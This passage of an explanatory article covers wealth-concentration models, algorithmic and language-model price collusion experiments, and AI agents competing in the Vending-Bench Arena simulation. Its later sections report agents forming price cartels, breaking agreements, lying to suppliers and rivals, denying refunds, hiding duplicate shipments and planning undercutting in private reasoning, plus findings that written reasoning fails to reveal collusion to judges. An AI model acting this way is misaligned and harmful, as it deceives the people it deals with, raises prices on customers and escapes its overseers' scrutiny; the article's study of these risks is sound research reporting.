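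With any number of agents, one of them ends up with everything in the limit, with probability 1. A's lead after the first two flips barely affects which agent that will be. A has $104 at that point, and because every flip is fair, its average final wealth must also be $104. A finishes with either $200 or nothing, so it has a 52 percent chance of owning everything and B has a 48 percent chance.

A small amount of redistribution prevents the collapse. After each trade, every agent pays a fraction τ of its wealth into a common pot, and the agents share the pot equally. If total wealth is W and there are N agents, *Oligarchy as a Phase Transition* (2015) gives the net gain of an agent with wealth w as

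τ × (W/N − w).

Redistribution moves money from agents above the average to agents below it. Suppose A has $190 and B has $10, with τ at 5 percent. B can win or lose only $2 in the next trade, but redistribution gives it $4.50. As B's wealth approaches zero, the stake does too, while the transfer rises toward $5, so B always moves back up. Any positive τ has this effect, although a very small one still leaves a large gap between the agents.

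The result changes if the richer agent also has better odds, as it might if money bought better information or advertising. *Twenty-five years of random asset exchange modeling* (2023) describes an extended model in which the coin is biased toward the richer agent. Inequality rises rapidly once this bias moves more wealth to richer agents than redistribution moves to poorer ones. Biased bets may therefore require a higher tax than fair ones.

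### Restaurants that live on reputation

The closest experimental match to the urn is a market in which customers can see how popular each seller has been. *CompeteAI* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2023) simulated a town with two restaurants and 50 customers, all run by GPT-4. Every customer had to eat at one of them once a day for 15 days. Each restaurant's agent could change the menu, hire or dismiss chefs, and advertise. It saw its own accounts, the latest customer comments, and its rival's menu, comments and customer numbers from the day before. Customers differed in income, taste and health, and read each restaurant's menu, advertisement, score and comments before choosing.

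In the run that Zhao and colleagues describe in detail, most customers chose the first restaurant on day 1 and gave it an average score of 7.2, against 6.0 for the other. The better score and comments brought in more customers the next day. The first restaurant also had more comments to learn from, while the second had so few customers that it could hardly tell whether its changes were working. Zhao and colleagues call this a Matthew effect, in which an early advantage brings further advantages.

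Zhao and colleagues count a run as winner-take-all if one restaurant has more than 80 percent of the customers from the end of the fifth day to the end of the run. This happened in six of the nine runs in which customers chose alone, but in only one of the six in which families, couples, friends and colleagues discussed where to eat and decided by majority. They also counted the reasons customers gave for their choices across all the runs. Reputation averaged 29.4 for individuals and 10.7 for groups, while wanting to try something new averaged 7.2 for individuals and 14.9 for groups. In terms of the urn model, groups behaved as if a were lower.

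That explanation is plausible, but it rests on very few runs, partly because each cost $50 to $90 in model fees. If grouping had no effect, a difference at least as large as six in nine against one in six would arise about 12 percent of the time. The experiment also doesn't show that luck alone can produce a dominant restaurant. In the detailed run, customers on day 1 preferred the first restaurant because it was cheaper and had a more varied menu, and its dishes were better. Both restaurants used the same model but had already made different choices. To separate luck from quality, an experimenter could assign the first day's customers at random and see whether the restaurant with more of them still won.

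The restaurants kept competing after one pulled ahead. In every run, each copied its rival's successful dishes, and average dish scores rose by 0.26 at one restaurant and 0.22 at the other between the first day and the last. A struggling restaurant could therefore improve its food and still fail to win back customers who were reading older comments. The biases and conventions of buyer agents, covered in a later section, can strengthen this effect.

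### Where early leads did not compound

A much larger simulation found that inequality fell slightly over time. Regmi, Pudasaini and Pun (2026), in *But How Would AI Agents Run a Town's Economy?*, put 100 language-model agents in a simulated version of Lakeside, a district of Pokhara in Nepal. The town had 762 registered businesses. The agents could work shifts, buy food and pay one another. Some owned businesses and could set prices and wages. The researchers ran 98 simulations and kept the 91 that passed their checks, which included matching every change in each agent's wealth to its recorded transactions.

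Wealth was very unequal from the start, so the town tests whether an existing lead grows. For runs under ordinary conditions, the results at the end were:

| Length of run | Number of runs | Gini coefficient | Wealth held by richest 10% | Agents that had moved to a different fifth of the wealth ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 weeks | 9 | 0.672 | 57.7% | 21% |
| 12 weeks | 4 | 0.654 | 54.1% | 45% |
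| 26 weeks | 1 | 0.643 | 51.2% | 46% |

The main reason seems to be that the agents did very little with their money. In one set of runs, Regmi and colleagues gave 5,000 rupees to each of 20 randomly chosen agents. Nearly two weeks later, the agents still had 96.7 percent of it. A cash lead can grow only if its owner invests it, for example in stock or lower prices, or risks it in trades, as in the yard-sale model. Business owners also rarely changed their prices. They called the price-setting tool about 18 times per run, out of some 28,000 tool calls, and changed the prices of about 0.3 percent of the items on the town's menus.

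Word of mouth was also weak. With the main model, Qwen3.8-27B, 97 percent of invitations to talk failed, mostly because the platform limited how many conversations an agent could be in at once. This probably closed off one way for a popular business to become more popular, although Regmi and colleagues did not test that.

Concentration may still have grown among the businesses, because the Gini coefficient measures only the money in the agents' wallets and bank accounts. When the researchers increased tourist arrivals twelvefold, business revenue rose 4.6 times but wages rose only 3 percent, so most of the extra money stayed with the businesses. The number of businesses making any sales rose from 304 to 458. This suggests that the tourists did not all go to a few businesses, but it doesn't show how evenly they spent their money. The longest result also comes from a single run, and when Regmi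 and colleagues replaced Qwen with gpt-oss-20b, the Gini coefficient was 5.8 percent higher.

Zhang and Shang (2026), in *AI Agent Economics*, started with identical agents instead. They put six language-model agents, based on GPT or DeepSeek models, in a simulated world for 25 days. Each agent began with 38 units of energy, which served as money, and dropped out if it ran out. It spent 3 units a day to stay alive and 0.08 on each call to its model. The agents could earn 14, 22 or 34 units by solving one of three cybersecurity problems offered each day. They could also talk, vote and give each other energy, but the prompts contained no instructions to trade, cooperate or compete.

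In a preliminary world with no paid work, the agents exchanged messages and held elections but never transferred energy. In 12 of the worlds with work, they made 86 transfers. Of the 34 transfers to agents too poor to cover the next day's charge, 32 gave the recipient enough to cover it. In the yard-sale model, wealth only drifts away from the poor, but here some agents gave wealth to poorer ones without being taxed.

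In half of those 12 worlds, the elected leader decided who got each day's work. In the other half, the agents held the same elections, but the system handed out work at random. Zhang and Shang measured inequality by averaging the Gini coefficients for energy and for the number of problems each agent had received. Giving leaders control over work raised this measure by 0.085 (p = 0.025, which just met the threshold the researchers had set in advance). But it also shortened the longest period that any agent went without work by 1.5 days on average, partly because there were fewer days when no work was handed out.

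Most of the increase came from energy, whose Gini coefficient rose by 0.149, compared with 0.020 for access to work. Energy inequality is an uncertain sign of growing dominance in these worlds, because the whole economy was running out of energy and a leader could outlast the others without accumulating much. The agents in the 12 worlds began with 2,736 units of energy between them, earned only 944 more, and survived for an average of about 11 days. Agents that had dropped out counted as having zero energy, so a lone survivor with a single unit would give a Gini coefficient of 0.83.

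In four other worlds, energy was only a number on the screen and no agent could run out. On about half of the days when leaders in these worlds handed out work, they gave it to agents that had already received more of it, compared with 13 percent in the worlds where energy mattered and leaders had control. The longest exclusion from work in each world rose to an average of 7.75 days, and the agents almost stopped making transfers. An early advantage in access to work was therefore more likely to grow when going without work could not kill an agent. It isn't clear how much of this the leaders chose, because with no deaths, all six agents were still competing for three problems on the last day.

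## How pricing agents arrive at monopoly prices together

Sellers can hold prices at the monopoly level through tacit collusion, without driving competitors out of the market, but each could earn more for a while by undercutting the rest. Some economists have therefore argued that sellers must communicate to keep prices high for long. Since 2020, researchers have tested this with software sellers that cannot exchange messages, and prices have often settled well above the competitive level.

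### Why cheating pays once

Suppose A and B make the same product at a cost of $10 a unit. Each decides how much to make, and the market sets the price:

price = 100 − total output.

Economists call this a Cournot market. In a Bertrand market, which most of the experiments below use, the sellers choose prices instead of quantities.

In the Nash equilibrium, each seller chooses its most profitable quantity given what the other makes. Both make 30 units, the price is $40 and each earns $900. A monopolist would make 45 units, charge $55 and earn $2,025. If A and B make 22.5 units each, the price is also $55 and each earns $1,012.50.

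But if B makes 22.5 units, A does best by making 33.75. The price falls to $43.75, and A earns about $1,139 while B earns about $759. In a single round, then, A should cheat. The same is true if both sellers know which round is the last. Both will cheat in that round whatever happened earlier, so neither can use it to punish cheating in the round before. This reasoning applies to each earlier round in turn, so both cheat from the start.

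An unknown end changes the calculation. Suppose each seller makes 22.5 units for as long as the other does, and switches permanently to 30 once anyone cheats. With a discount factor γ, cooperation is worth 1,012.5 ÷ (1 − γ), while cheating is worth 1,139 now plus 900γ ÷ (1 − γ) later. Cooperation is worth at least as much if

γ ≥ (1,139 − 1,012.5) ÷ (1,139 − 900) ≈ 0.53.

At γ = 0.9, cooperation is worth $10,125 and cheating $9,239, but at γ = 0.4 cheating is slightly better. The threat is credible because once both sellers make 30 units, neither gains by changing its output alone. More sellers make cooperation harder, since each gets a smaller share of the monopoly profit. The threshold for γ is 0.57 with three sellers and 0.75 with ten.

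Sufficiently patient players can sustain almost any average payoff this way, a general result known as the folk theorem. A and B could therefore settle on 22.5 units, but also on 25 or 28, and theory doesn't explain how they would agree on one without talking.

### Sellers that learn by trial and error

Q-learning is a simple form of reinforcement learning. The program keeps a table with a row for each situation and a column for each price it may charge. The entry Q(s, p) estimates the total discounted profit from charging p in situation s and pricing as well as possible afterwards. After each round, the program updates the entry it has just used:

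new Q(s, p) = (1 − α) × old Q(s, p) + α × (profit + γ × best entry for the next situation).

The learning rate α sets how far one result moves the estimate. Suppose the old entry is 5.00, the seller earns 0.30, and the best entry for the next situation is 5.20. If γ is 0.95, the part in brackets is 5.24, and if α is 0.1, the entry rises to 5.024. The program sometimes acts at random, like the apple-gathering agents described earlier, but does so less often as training continues.

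In pricing experiments, the situation is typically the pair of prices from the previous round, so a program can learn to respond to a rival's price cut. With 15 permitted prices, there are 225 situations and 3,375 entries, and the program has to try most of them many times. Its rival is learning too, so the right value for each entry keeps changing. The standard proof that Q-learning finds the best strategy doesn't apply here because it assumes an unchanging environment.

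Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, set two such programs against each other. Each seller's share of potential customers depends on both prices:

qᵢ = e^((2 − pᵢ)/0.25) ÷ (e^((2 − p₁)/0.25) + e^((2 − p₂)/0.25) + 1).

The 2 is the product's quality, the 0.25 sets how different the two products seem to customers, and the final 1 represents customers who buy nothing. Each unit costs $1 to make. At the Nash equilibrium, both sellers charge $1.47 and earn $22.30 per 100 potential customers. A monopolist that owned both products would charge about $1.92 and earn $33.75 on each. If both sellers charged that price, one could cut its price to about $1.66 and earn $41 in that round, while its rival earned $20.

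Calvano and colleagues measure collusion with the profit gain:

profit gain = (average profit − Nash profit) ÷ (monopoly profit − Nash profit).

The profit gain is 0 when sellers earn what they would under competition and 1 when they earn what they would under a perfectly shared monopoly. If those amounts are $22.30 and $33.75 per seller, average earnings of $29 give a profit gain of 6.70 ÷ 11.45, or 0.59. In experiments with two sellers, the profit gain was typically between 0.7 and 0.9, although the pricing programs had no way to communicate and nobody had told them to cooperate.

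To find out what kept prices high, Calvano and colleagues waited until the programs had settled, then forced one of them to cut its price for a single round. The other program cut its own price in the next round. Both prices then returned to their earlier levels over several rounds. The programs seemed to have learned a milder version of the threat in the worked example, with a punishment that fades instead of lasting forever.

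### Whether the punishment is real

Critics doubt both the explanation and its relevance to real markets. Abada and Lambin argue that prices like these can result from programs exploring too little. A program that rarely tries undercutting at the right moment may never learn that undercutting is profitable. Den Boer, Meylahn and Schinkel (2022) also question whether firms would use Q-learning, because it learns slowly and a competitor could exploit it. Calvano and colleagues' programs needed hundreds of thousands of rounds to settle. 500,000 rounds would take about 1,370 years at one price change a day, or most of a year at one a minute, and the program would charge random prices for much of that time. A firm could train its program in a simulation first, but it would need a good model of its customers and of the rival's program.

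*Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence* (2026) tests the punishment explanation most directly. It rebuilt Calvano and colleagues' market and examined 1,024 pairs of trained programs with learning switched off, so that each program's last price and its rival's completely determined their next prices. For 914 of these pairs, every possible combination of starting prices led to the same pattern. Prices would therefore return to that pattern after any disturbance, whether or not anyone was being punished. When the researchers forced one seller to raise its price, which helps its rival, the rival responded as it did to a price cut. The paper concludes that prices stay high because the programs never try undercutting, even though it would be profitable.

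This result changes what the forced price cut can show, but the sellers still charge high prices. *Learning to Charge More* (2025) gives a mathematical reason to expect both outcomes. Under some conditions, Q-learning sellers choose the high price whatever happened in the previous round, so they don't punish price cuts. Under others, they learn the permanent return to competition described above.

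Other learning methods may produce more convincing punishments. *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing* (2026) repeated the forced price cut and compared the seller's profit over 100 rounds with what it would have earned without the cut. Its sellers punished the cut more consistently than Calvano and colleagues' Q-learning programs did, but the cut was still profitable in some simulations. About a fifth of those simulations showed a pattern of punishment, but it was too weak to deter the cut, and more training did not strengthen it.

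Whether the punishment is real affects how long the $1.92 price will last, though not what a customer pays today. If the price is high only because the sellers haven't discovered undercutting, a new competitor or a better learning program could profit by trying it. A real punishment would take that profit away.

Some evidence on pricing software also comes from real markets. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues cite a 2016 study that found automated repricing was widespread on Amazon Marketplace. A 2026 study by Adams and colleagues found that markups grew faster at firms that adopted AI pricing. This doesn't prove collusion, since software that predicts demand better could also raise a firm's markup.

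### Language models and the wording of a prompt

The objection about training time does not apply to language models, because they can set sensible prices from the first day. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer tested GPT-4 in Calvano and colleagues' market in December 2023 and January 2024. Two copies of the model set prices for 300 rounds. As in Lee's experiment, each copy could see only a record of past rounds and its own notes. The goal in the prompt was the highest long-run profit, with no mention of collusion.

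Fish and colleagues used two versions of the prompt, both of which encouraged the model to explore different strategies. One also told it not to "take actions which undermine profitability". The other encouraged risky experiments and reminded the model that it would usually sell more by pricing below its competitor. They ran each version 21 times and compared the last 50 rounds.

Prices were above the Nash level with both prompts. With the undercutting prompt, they averaged $1.69, and average profits corresponded to a profit gain of 0.55. With the profitability prompt, prices were higher, sometimes above the monopoly price, and total profits were close to those of a monopolist. The change in emphasis was enough to alter prices, even though the reminder about undercutting gave the model no new information. When Fish and colleagues asked GPT-4 whether a lower price would sell more, it answered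 yes in 20 out of 20 trials with either prompt.

In another test, the two sellers received different prompts. Both still charged more than the Nash price, but the seller with the undercutting prompt earned more than the other. The prompt that was best for the pair when both sellers used it was therefore the less profitable one when their prompts differed.

The models' notes suggest that they kept prices high partly to avoid price wars. Of 88,419 sentences in their plans, 239 mentioned a price war, and a text classifier labeled 221 of those as being about avoiding one. To test whether such sentences affected prices, Fish and colleagues restarted the simulation at various early rounds and replaced one model's notes with a warning against price wars. The model's next price rose by 4 cents on average. When they used a plan to undercut instead, the price fell by almost as much. Both replacements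 also erased the model's other notes, but that can't explain why they had opposite effects.

The models wrote about price wars much harsher than their rivals' actual responses to price cuts. With the profitability prompt, a seller whose rival had cut its price by 10 cents cut its own by about 1 cent on average in the next round, and about half of that cut carried over to the round after. With the undercutting prompt, the response was only a fifth of a cent. A seller that undercuts the monopoly price by 26 cents for one round, then returns to it, earns an extra $7 from the undercutting. If the average response under the profitability prompt also holds for such a large cut, the rival's response costs the seller less than $3 over the later rounds. Undercutting would therefore have been profitable, as *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence* found for Q-learning. The language models seem to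 have avoided undercutting partly because they expected a severe response that they had not seen.

Theory predicts that less patient sellers will collude less. But when Fish and colleagues added an instruction to prefer profit sooner rather than later, the average price over 12 runs was still $1.69. The agents mentioned price wars more often in their plans, perhaps because the instruction drew their attention to the future. The instruction also gave no discount factor, so the model could follow it and still be patient enough to keep prices high.

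In February 2026, Fish and colleagues repeated the test with a newer model, GPT-5.2, using the profitability prompt. Over 21 runs, the average price was $1.79, and average profits corresponded to a profit gain of 0.43. GPT-5.2 still priced well above the competitive level, but its profits were further from a monopolist's than GPT-4's had been with the same prompt.

### Telling the model not to collude

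Riemer, Tosato and colleagues (2026), in *Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements*, tested whether a seller could prevent this by telling its agent not to collude. They used the same market. Their main model was DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a small open model that writes out its reasoning before it answers. They ran each prompt 20 times, for 300 rounds each time, and started every run with prices within 5 cents of the Nash level to see whether prices would stay there. They later ran some of the prompts on GPT-5.4.

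| Model | Instruction | Average price | Profit gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek, 7B | Maximise profit | $1.67 | 0.44 |
| DeepSeek, 7B | Maximise profit and collude | $1.78 | 0.61 |
| DeepSeek, 7B | Maximise profit, avoid collusion | $1.90 | 0.19 |
| DeepSeek, 7B | The same, with a definition of a cartel | $2.07 | 0.01 |
| GPT-5.4 | Maximise profit | $1.55 | 0.20 |
| GPT-5.4 | Maximise profit, avoid collusion | $1.47 | 0.00 |

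The instruction to avoid collusion lowered the DeepSeek model's profit gain but raised its prices. If both sellers had charged a steady $1.90, their profit gain would have been almost 1. The actual gain was 0.19, so the prices must have been erratic, either far apart between the two sellers or changing from round to round. Customers paid more even though the sellers didn't benefit, so a profit gain close to 0 is not enough to show that a market is competitive.

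GPT-5.4's price fell to the Nash level, as a careful user would hope. This result, from Riemer and colleagues' own experiments, is an exception to the claim in their conference slides that reasoning agents such as those based on DeepSeek-R1 tend to collude "regardless of their prompt". They explain the DeepSeek model's results by suggesting that it may have had trouble with the longer prompts.

The small model also overprices when it is the only seller and has nobody to collude with. It charged $2.14 on average and earned 72 percent of the highest possible profit. When told to maximise demand instead, it charged $1.92 and earned 88 percent. Some of its high pricing against a rival may therefore be poor optimisation rather than coordination. But adding sellers lowered its prices, as the theory of collusion predicts. With three sellers, and with demand adjusted to keep the Nash and monopoly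 prices roughly unchanged, the profit gain under the plain profit prompt was 0.15.

Changes that might have disrupted the sellers had less effect. Random demand shocks of up to 50 percent left the profit gain at 0.46. Telling the model that the government was monitoring its behaviour lowered the gain to 0.28, and adding a second model that could fine the sellers lowered it to 0.39. With only 20 runs each, either reduction could be due to chance.

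Riemer and colleagues then asked whether the model's written reasoning reveals collusion. They selected 50 points in earlier runs that had led to higher profits and 50 that had led to lower ones, and compared the model's internal activity while it was reasoning at each. They used the difference as a steering vector, which they added to or subtracted from that activity in new runs. Subtracting it reduced the profit gain to 0.01, and adding it raised the gain to 0.78. But another language model, judging from the written reasoning whether the sellers were colluding, put the probability at 32 to 34 percent throughout. Tests with seven judge models also found no reliable connection between these judgments and the profit gain.

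This is consistent with Fish and colleagues' finding that a sentence about price wars can raise prices, because text can influence a price even if some of what determines the price never appears in the text. But it means that an owner can't rule out collusion by reading the model's reasoning. Nor can an owner rule it out by asking the model beforehand. In October 2024, Fish and colleagues asked ChatGPT whether it would lead them to collude if it helped set their prices, and received an assurance that it would not. Riemer and colleagues conclude that regulators should test how such agents behave before firms may use them, a proposal discussed in the section on rules for the economy.

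### Dividing the products

Sellers can also avoid competing by each taking a different product. In *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents*, Lin, Ojha and colleagues (2024) had two firms each decide how much to produce of the same two products. In the main setting, one firm could make the first product for $40 a unit and the second for $50, and the other firm had the opposite costs. The price of each product was 100 minus half its total output. The firms could not communicate, and they did not know that the game would last 50 rounds.

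At the Nash equilibrium, both firms make both products, and the cheaper producer has about 64 percent of each market. The price is $63.33, and each firm earns about $1,444 a round. If each firm makes only the product it can make cheaply and charges the monopoly price of $70, each earns $1,800.

In one GPT-4.1 run that Lin and colleagues describe, each firm ended up with a whole market, so the concentration index for each product was 10,000. The researchers measure harm to customers by consumer surplus, the difference between what customers were willing to pay and what they paid. In this run, consumer surplus was 73 percent of its competitive level. Under full monopoly pricing it would have been 67 percent, so the firms had taken most of the available gain from customers.

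Some specialisation is sensible when each firm makes one product at a lower cost, so Lin and colleagues also tried smaller cost differences. With costs of $49 and $50, the firms still divided the products. They also ran GPT-4.1 five times at each of three levels of randomness, both with the original cost difference and with equal costs. Concentration was significantly higher than at the Nash equilibrium, and consumer surplus was significantly lower. Lin and colleagues tested five other models from 2024 and 2025, from OpenAI, DeepSeek, Anthropic and Google. Many of the models divided the products, but only a few also restricted output enough to hurt customers.

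After leaving a market, the firms never returned to it. Lin and colleagues take this as a sign that the models understood the other firm would retaliate. That may be right, but the firms also had little to gain by returning. At full monopoly prices in the main setting, a firm that re-entered its rival's market would raise its own earnings for that round from $1,800 to $2,000 and cost the rival $600. The firms also carried written plans from round to round, so they may have just kept doing what had worked. Forcing one firm to re-enter and watching the other's response would help separate these explanations, although the Q-learning results show that a return to an old pattern is easily mistaken for retaliation.

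### Auctions

The same problem arises when buyers and sellers both name prices. In a double auction, buyers submit bids, sellers submit asking prices, and a trade occurs when a bid is at least as high as an asking price. *Evaluating LLM Agent Collusion in Double Auctions* (Agrawal et al., 2025) studied language models as the sellers in such a market. The sellers colluded more when they could message one another. How much they colluded also depended on the model and on whether an authority figure monitored them or put them under time pressure.

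The forum post *An inquiry into emergent collusion in Large Language Models* tested 13 models from 2025 or earlier in another auction, with three buyers, three sellers and eight rounds. The agents had an optional chat channel, and the prompt did not suggest a use for it. Sellers used the channel to propose minimum prices and to take turns making the best sale. OpenAI's o3 then read the records and scored each game from 0 to 10 for illegal conduct. The share of games scoring at least 7 ranged from 19 percent for Grok 3 Beta to 75 percent for Grok 4.

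These percentages measure open agreements, so they are weak evidence about tacit collusion. They also depend heavily on the judge. In some games where sellers could not message each other, o3 gave scores of 9 or 10 because a seller and a buyer had agreed on a price, which is ordinary bargaining in most markets. The score is based on what the agents wrote and did, not on how much prices rose.

Buyers can also collude. Fish and colleagues had two copies of GPT-4 bid repeatedly for an item that was worth the same to both, with the highest bidder paying its own bid. Competition should push the bids up to the item's value and leave the bidders almost no profit. In 12 runs, the researchers stressed in the prompt that higher bids win more often, and the average profit was 0.6 percent of the item's value. In another 12, they stressed that lower bids cost less, and the profit was 11.5 percent, with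 the auctioneer losing the difference.

### What the customer faces

Customers protect themselves from a high price by buying elsewhere. When two sellers charge the same monopoly price, switching saves nothing, and the only other choice is to go without. In the worked example, the move from competition to a shared monopoly raises the price from $40 to $55 and cuts sales from 60 units to 45. Consumer surplus falls by $787.50, from $1,800 to $1,012.50. The sellers together gain $225 of that. The remaining $562.50 goes to no one, because some customers who would have paid more than the product costs to make no longer buy it. The concentration index, which doesn't include prices, stays at 5,000 throughout.

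A shared monopoly can be easier to break than a single firm's, because both sellers are still in business with stock to sell, and either can undercut the other at any time. In the lobby, by contrast, once B and C have closed, customers have to wait for a new seller to arrive. But competition authorities may find a shared monopoly harder to challenge, because neither seller is dominant and the two may never have made an agreement. Agents that can write to each other may leave clearer evidence of one, as some did when they formed cartels by email in Vending-Bench Arena.

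## What language models do when they run competing businesses

The sellers in most pricing experiments can only choose a price or a quantity, but the language-model agents in Vending-Bench Arena also negotiate with suppliers, manage stock and cash, deal with customers and write to one another. In 2026, Andon Labs, a San Francisco start-up that tests AI agents, published results from several rounds. Some agents formed cartels or tried to control what their rivals could buy, while others refused to collude.

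### How the simulation works

Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2* describes the solo version, in which a model starts with $500 and runs one vending machine for a simulated year. It pays $2 a day for the machine's spot, and the run ends early if it fails to pay for more than ten days in a row. It searches the internet for wholesalers, orders by email and moves goods from a storeroom to the machine. Some suppliers overcharge or change the terms after agreeing to them, and others go out of business. Unhappy customers can write in to demand refunds. According to the prompt, the model will be judged "solely on your bank account balance" at the end of the year.

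The Arena puts several of these businesses at one location. *Emergent Misaligned Communication in Long-Horizon Multi-Agent LLM Commerce* (Li, Acquisti and colleagues, 2026) analysed 20 Arena games, most with four agents. The agents share the same customers, see each other's prices and stock, and can send each other money or goods. An email reaches only the agent it is addressed to. Li and colleagues also searched the archived instructions and found nothing that directed or forbade the agents to deceive or collude.

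The agents could complain about each other to a management address. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026) reports that every message sent there got the same automatic reply, saying the complaint "may or may not be acted upon". Management never intervened. According to the Japanese site TechFeed, the agents in the July round knew their rivals were AIs, but human pseudonyms hid which model ran which machine.

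TechRepublic describes the agents' goal as making more money than the other models, which would give them another reason to harm rivals because it rewards rank. But according to Li and colleagues, each agent was scored on its own cumulative profit, and profit is also the only goal in the solo prompt.

### The rounds of 2026

In February, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 competed with the older Claude Opus 4.5, Google's Gemini 3 Pro and OpenAI's GPT-5.2, according to Inc. Opus 4.6 organised a price cartel by email. Li and colleagues reproduce a message in which it proposed to Gemini 3 Pro that they charge $2.50 for standard items and $3.00 for water, and claimed that two other operators were already discussing the idea. *Agentic Copyright, Data Scraping & AI Governance* (2026) quotes its later remark that "my pricing coordination worked". Futurism reports that Opus 4.6 also sent rivals to expensive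 suppliers and sold stock at a markup to those that had run short.

GPT-5.5 won in April without such methods. The claim first spread through a post by Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, which makes the model. According to Blockchain.News' *GPT‑5.5 Beats Claude Opus 4.7 in Andon Labs’ Vending‑Bench Arena* (2026), he cited Andon Labs' results and said that GPT-5.5 had used clean tactics while Opus 4.7 lied to suppliers and denied refunds. Altman has an obvious interest in the comparison, but Andon Labs' later posts support it. They report that in five further games GPT-5.5 never accepted an invitation to collude, and that the prices it quoted to suppliers were real.

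Refusing to join a cartel may have helped GPT-5.5, because a seller outside a cartel can undercut its members, and Andon Labs notes that Arena customers almost always choose the cheapest option. The final balances can't show how much of GPT-5.5's success came from refusing.

Claude Opus 4.8 behaved better than its predecessors but ran a worse business. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) says that Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 and another Anthropic model, Mythos Preview, had formed cartels, lied about paying refunds and used their control of supplies to dictate a rival's prices. Price-fixing was the only one of these practices that Andon Labs found in Opus 4.8, and it found less of it. But Opus 4.8 sent about thirty times as much money to fraudulent wholesalers as Opus 4.7 did, and it kept charging more for Coke than its rivals did, even after sales stopped. Some of its restraint may reflect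 weaker business skills.

When Opus 4.8 turned down a chance to collude, it usually seemed to do so because of the possible consequences. In one case it wrote that raising prices together was "probably against the rules". An older model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, had refused on ethical grounds. In a simulation where management never acts, an agent deterred only by the threat of punishment has less reason to hold back once it learns that none is coming.

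In June, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 played five games against Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that Fable 5 started every cartel, and that Opus 4.8 accepted invitations to join but GPT-5.5 never did. Fable 5 still finished last. In one run it called price-fixing "unethical and illegal, even in a simulation", but later considered proposing it as "market stabilization". However, it refused to commit insurance fraud, even when Andon Labs tried to make it do so.

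Five games are too few to show that Fable 5 was generally more likely to collude, so Andon Labs ran other business simulations, 12 with each model. Fable 5 formed cartels in nine and Opus 4.8 in four. If the two models were equally likely to collude, a gap at least this large would arise about 10 percent of the time. Fable 5 also sent roughly six times as many emails to other agents, which gave it more chances to propose a deal. The number of emails only partly explains the gap, because the share of Fable 5's emails that proposed coordination was also more than double Opus 4.8's.

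Claude Opus 5 went further in July, when it competed against GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. It proposed or joined a price cartel in all six games and broke 11 agreements, while Sol broke two and Kimi K3 broke one. TechRepublic reports that Opus 5 paid customers $8.54 in refunds across the six games, while Sol paid $655 and still won.

In the next round, which reversed the pattern, Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (24 September 2026) found no collusion in four games among these three models. Opus 5.5 considered collusion about thirty times and rejected it each time. But all three models deceived suppliers. GPT-6 Sol, the first GPT model that Andon Labs had seen do so, also kept goods it had never been charged for. Grok 4.7, from Elon Musk's company xAI, wrote in its notes a policy of hiding duplicate shipments, and it also lied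 to rivals.

A lie to a supplier can also affect rivals, because cheaper stock lets a seller undercut them. In one solo run, Opus 5.5 was paying $1.35 for each soda but told a second supplier that it paid $1.00, and that supplier matched the false price. In the Arena, saving 35 cents a can would let a seller cut its price by that much and keep the same margin.

### Solo scores are not Arena scores

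Several press reports gave Opus 5's solo score as its result against rivals. TechRepublic attributes an average balance of $11,182 to "competitive vending machine operation", but that is the average from Opus 5's solo runs. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) says Opus 5 finished with the highest balance in the game against Sol and Kimi K3. According to TechFeed, Sol finished first in the Arena with about $7,400, followed by Opus 5 with about $7,000 and Kimi K3 with about $3,200.

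The two tests often rank models differently:

| Model | Solo average | Arena average | Arena round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | $11,182 | about $7,000 | July |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | $9,619 | about $7,400 | July |
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 | $10,530 | September |
| Grok 4.7 | $10,537 | $7,930 | September |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 | $8,094 | September |

Opus 5 made more than GPT-5.6 Sol when each ran a business alone. In competition, Opus 5 broke 11 agreements and made slightly less than GPT-5.6 Sol, which broke two. GPT-5.5 also finished ahead of Opus 4.7 in competition, although it averaged only $7,524 alone, compared with $10,937 for Opus 4.7. The confusion in the press makes Opus 5's conduct look more profitable than it was, because a reader who sees $11,182 beside a list of broken agreements would reasonably conclude that cheating had won the game.

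### What the tactics do to rivals

A price floor keeps every seller in business, but one seller can also use it to undercut the others. In July, when all three agents were paying $1.50 for a bottle, GPT-5.6 Sol proposed that nobody sell one for less than $2.15. Once the others had agreed, it cut its own price to $2.14, according to a TechCrunch report summarised by the blogger Manton Reece (2026). Suppose the location sells 90 bottles a day and every customer picks the cheapest. If all three agents charge $2.15, each sells 30 bottles and makes $19.50. If Sol charges $2.14, it sells all 90 and makes $57.60. Its rivals sell nothing until they notice, and their promise not to go below $2.15 keeps them from responding.

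Opus 5 used agreements in a similar way. According to TechFeed, Opus 5 offered to stop cutting prices as part of a truce, but in its private reasoning it planned to keep undercutting on the products with the highest margins. It also dropped an agreement with Kimi K3 and did not tell it for a week, during which both competitors were undercutting Opus 5.

Other price floors held. After one agreement, Opus 4.8 raised the prices of its main drinks by about 34 percent and later wrote that "the collusion held perfectly". Customers paid the higher prices, and the rivals who kept to the agreement presumably gained.

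Competitors that divide a market no longer need to watch each other's prices. Opus 5 proposed that each agent sell different products, and Andon Labs found that Opus 4.8 made similar arrangements. Firms in Lin and colleagues' production experiments came to specialise without exchanging messages, but the Arena agents could propose specialising to each other.

Opus 5 also turned down one price floor because it might violate the Sherman Act, the main American law against cartels. American courts treat agreements between competitors to divide a market as illegal in much the same way as agreements to fix prices, so Opus 5's objection to the price floor was not a general refusal to break competition law.

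An agent that controls a competitor's supply has power over that competitor's costs. Fable 5 planned to make a competitor its wholesale customer, "locking him into a dependent relationship where I control the supply chain". Opus 5 started wholesaling without being told to, and offered rivals bulk discounts if they followed its retail prices.

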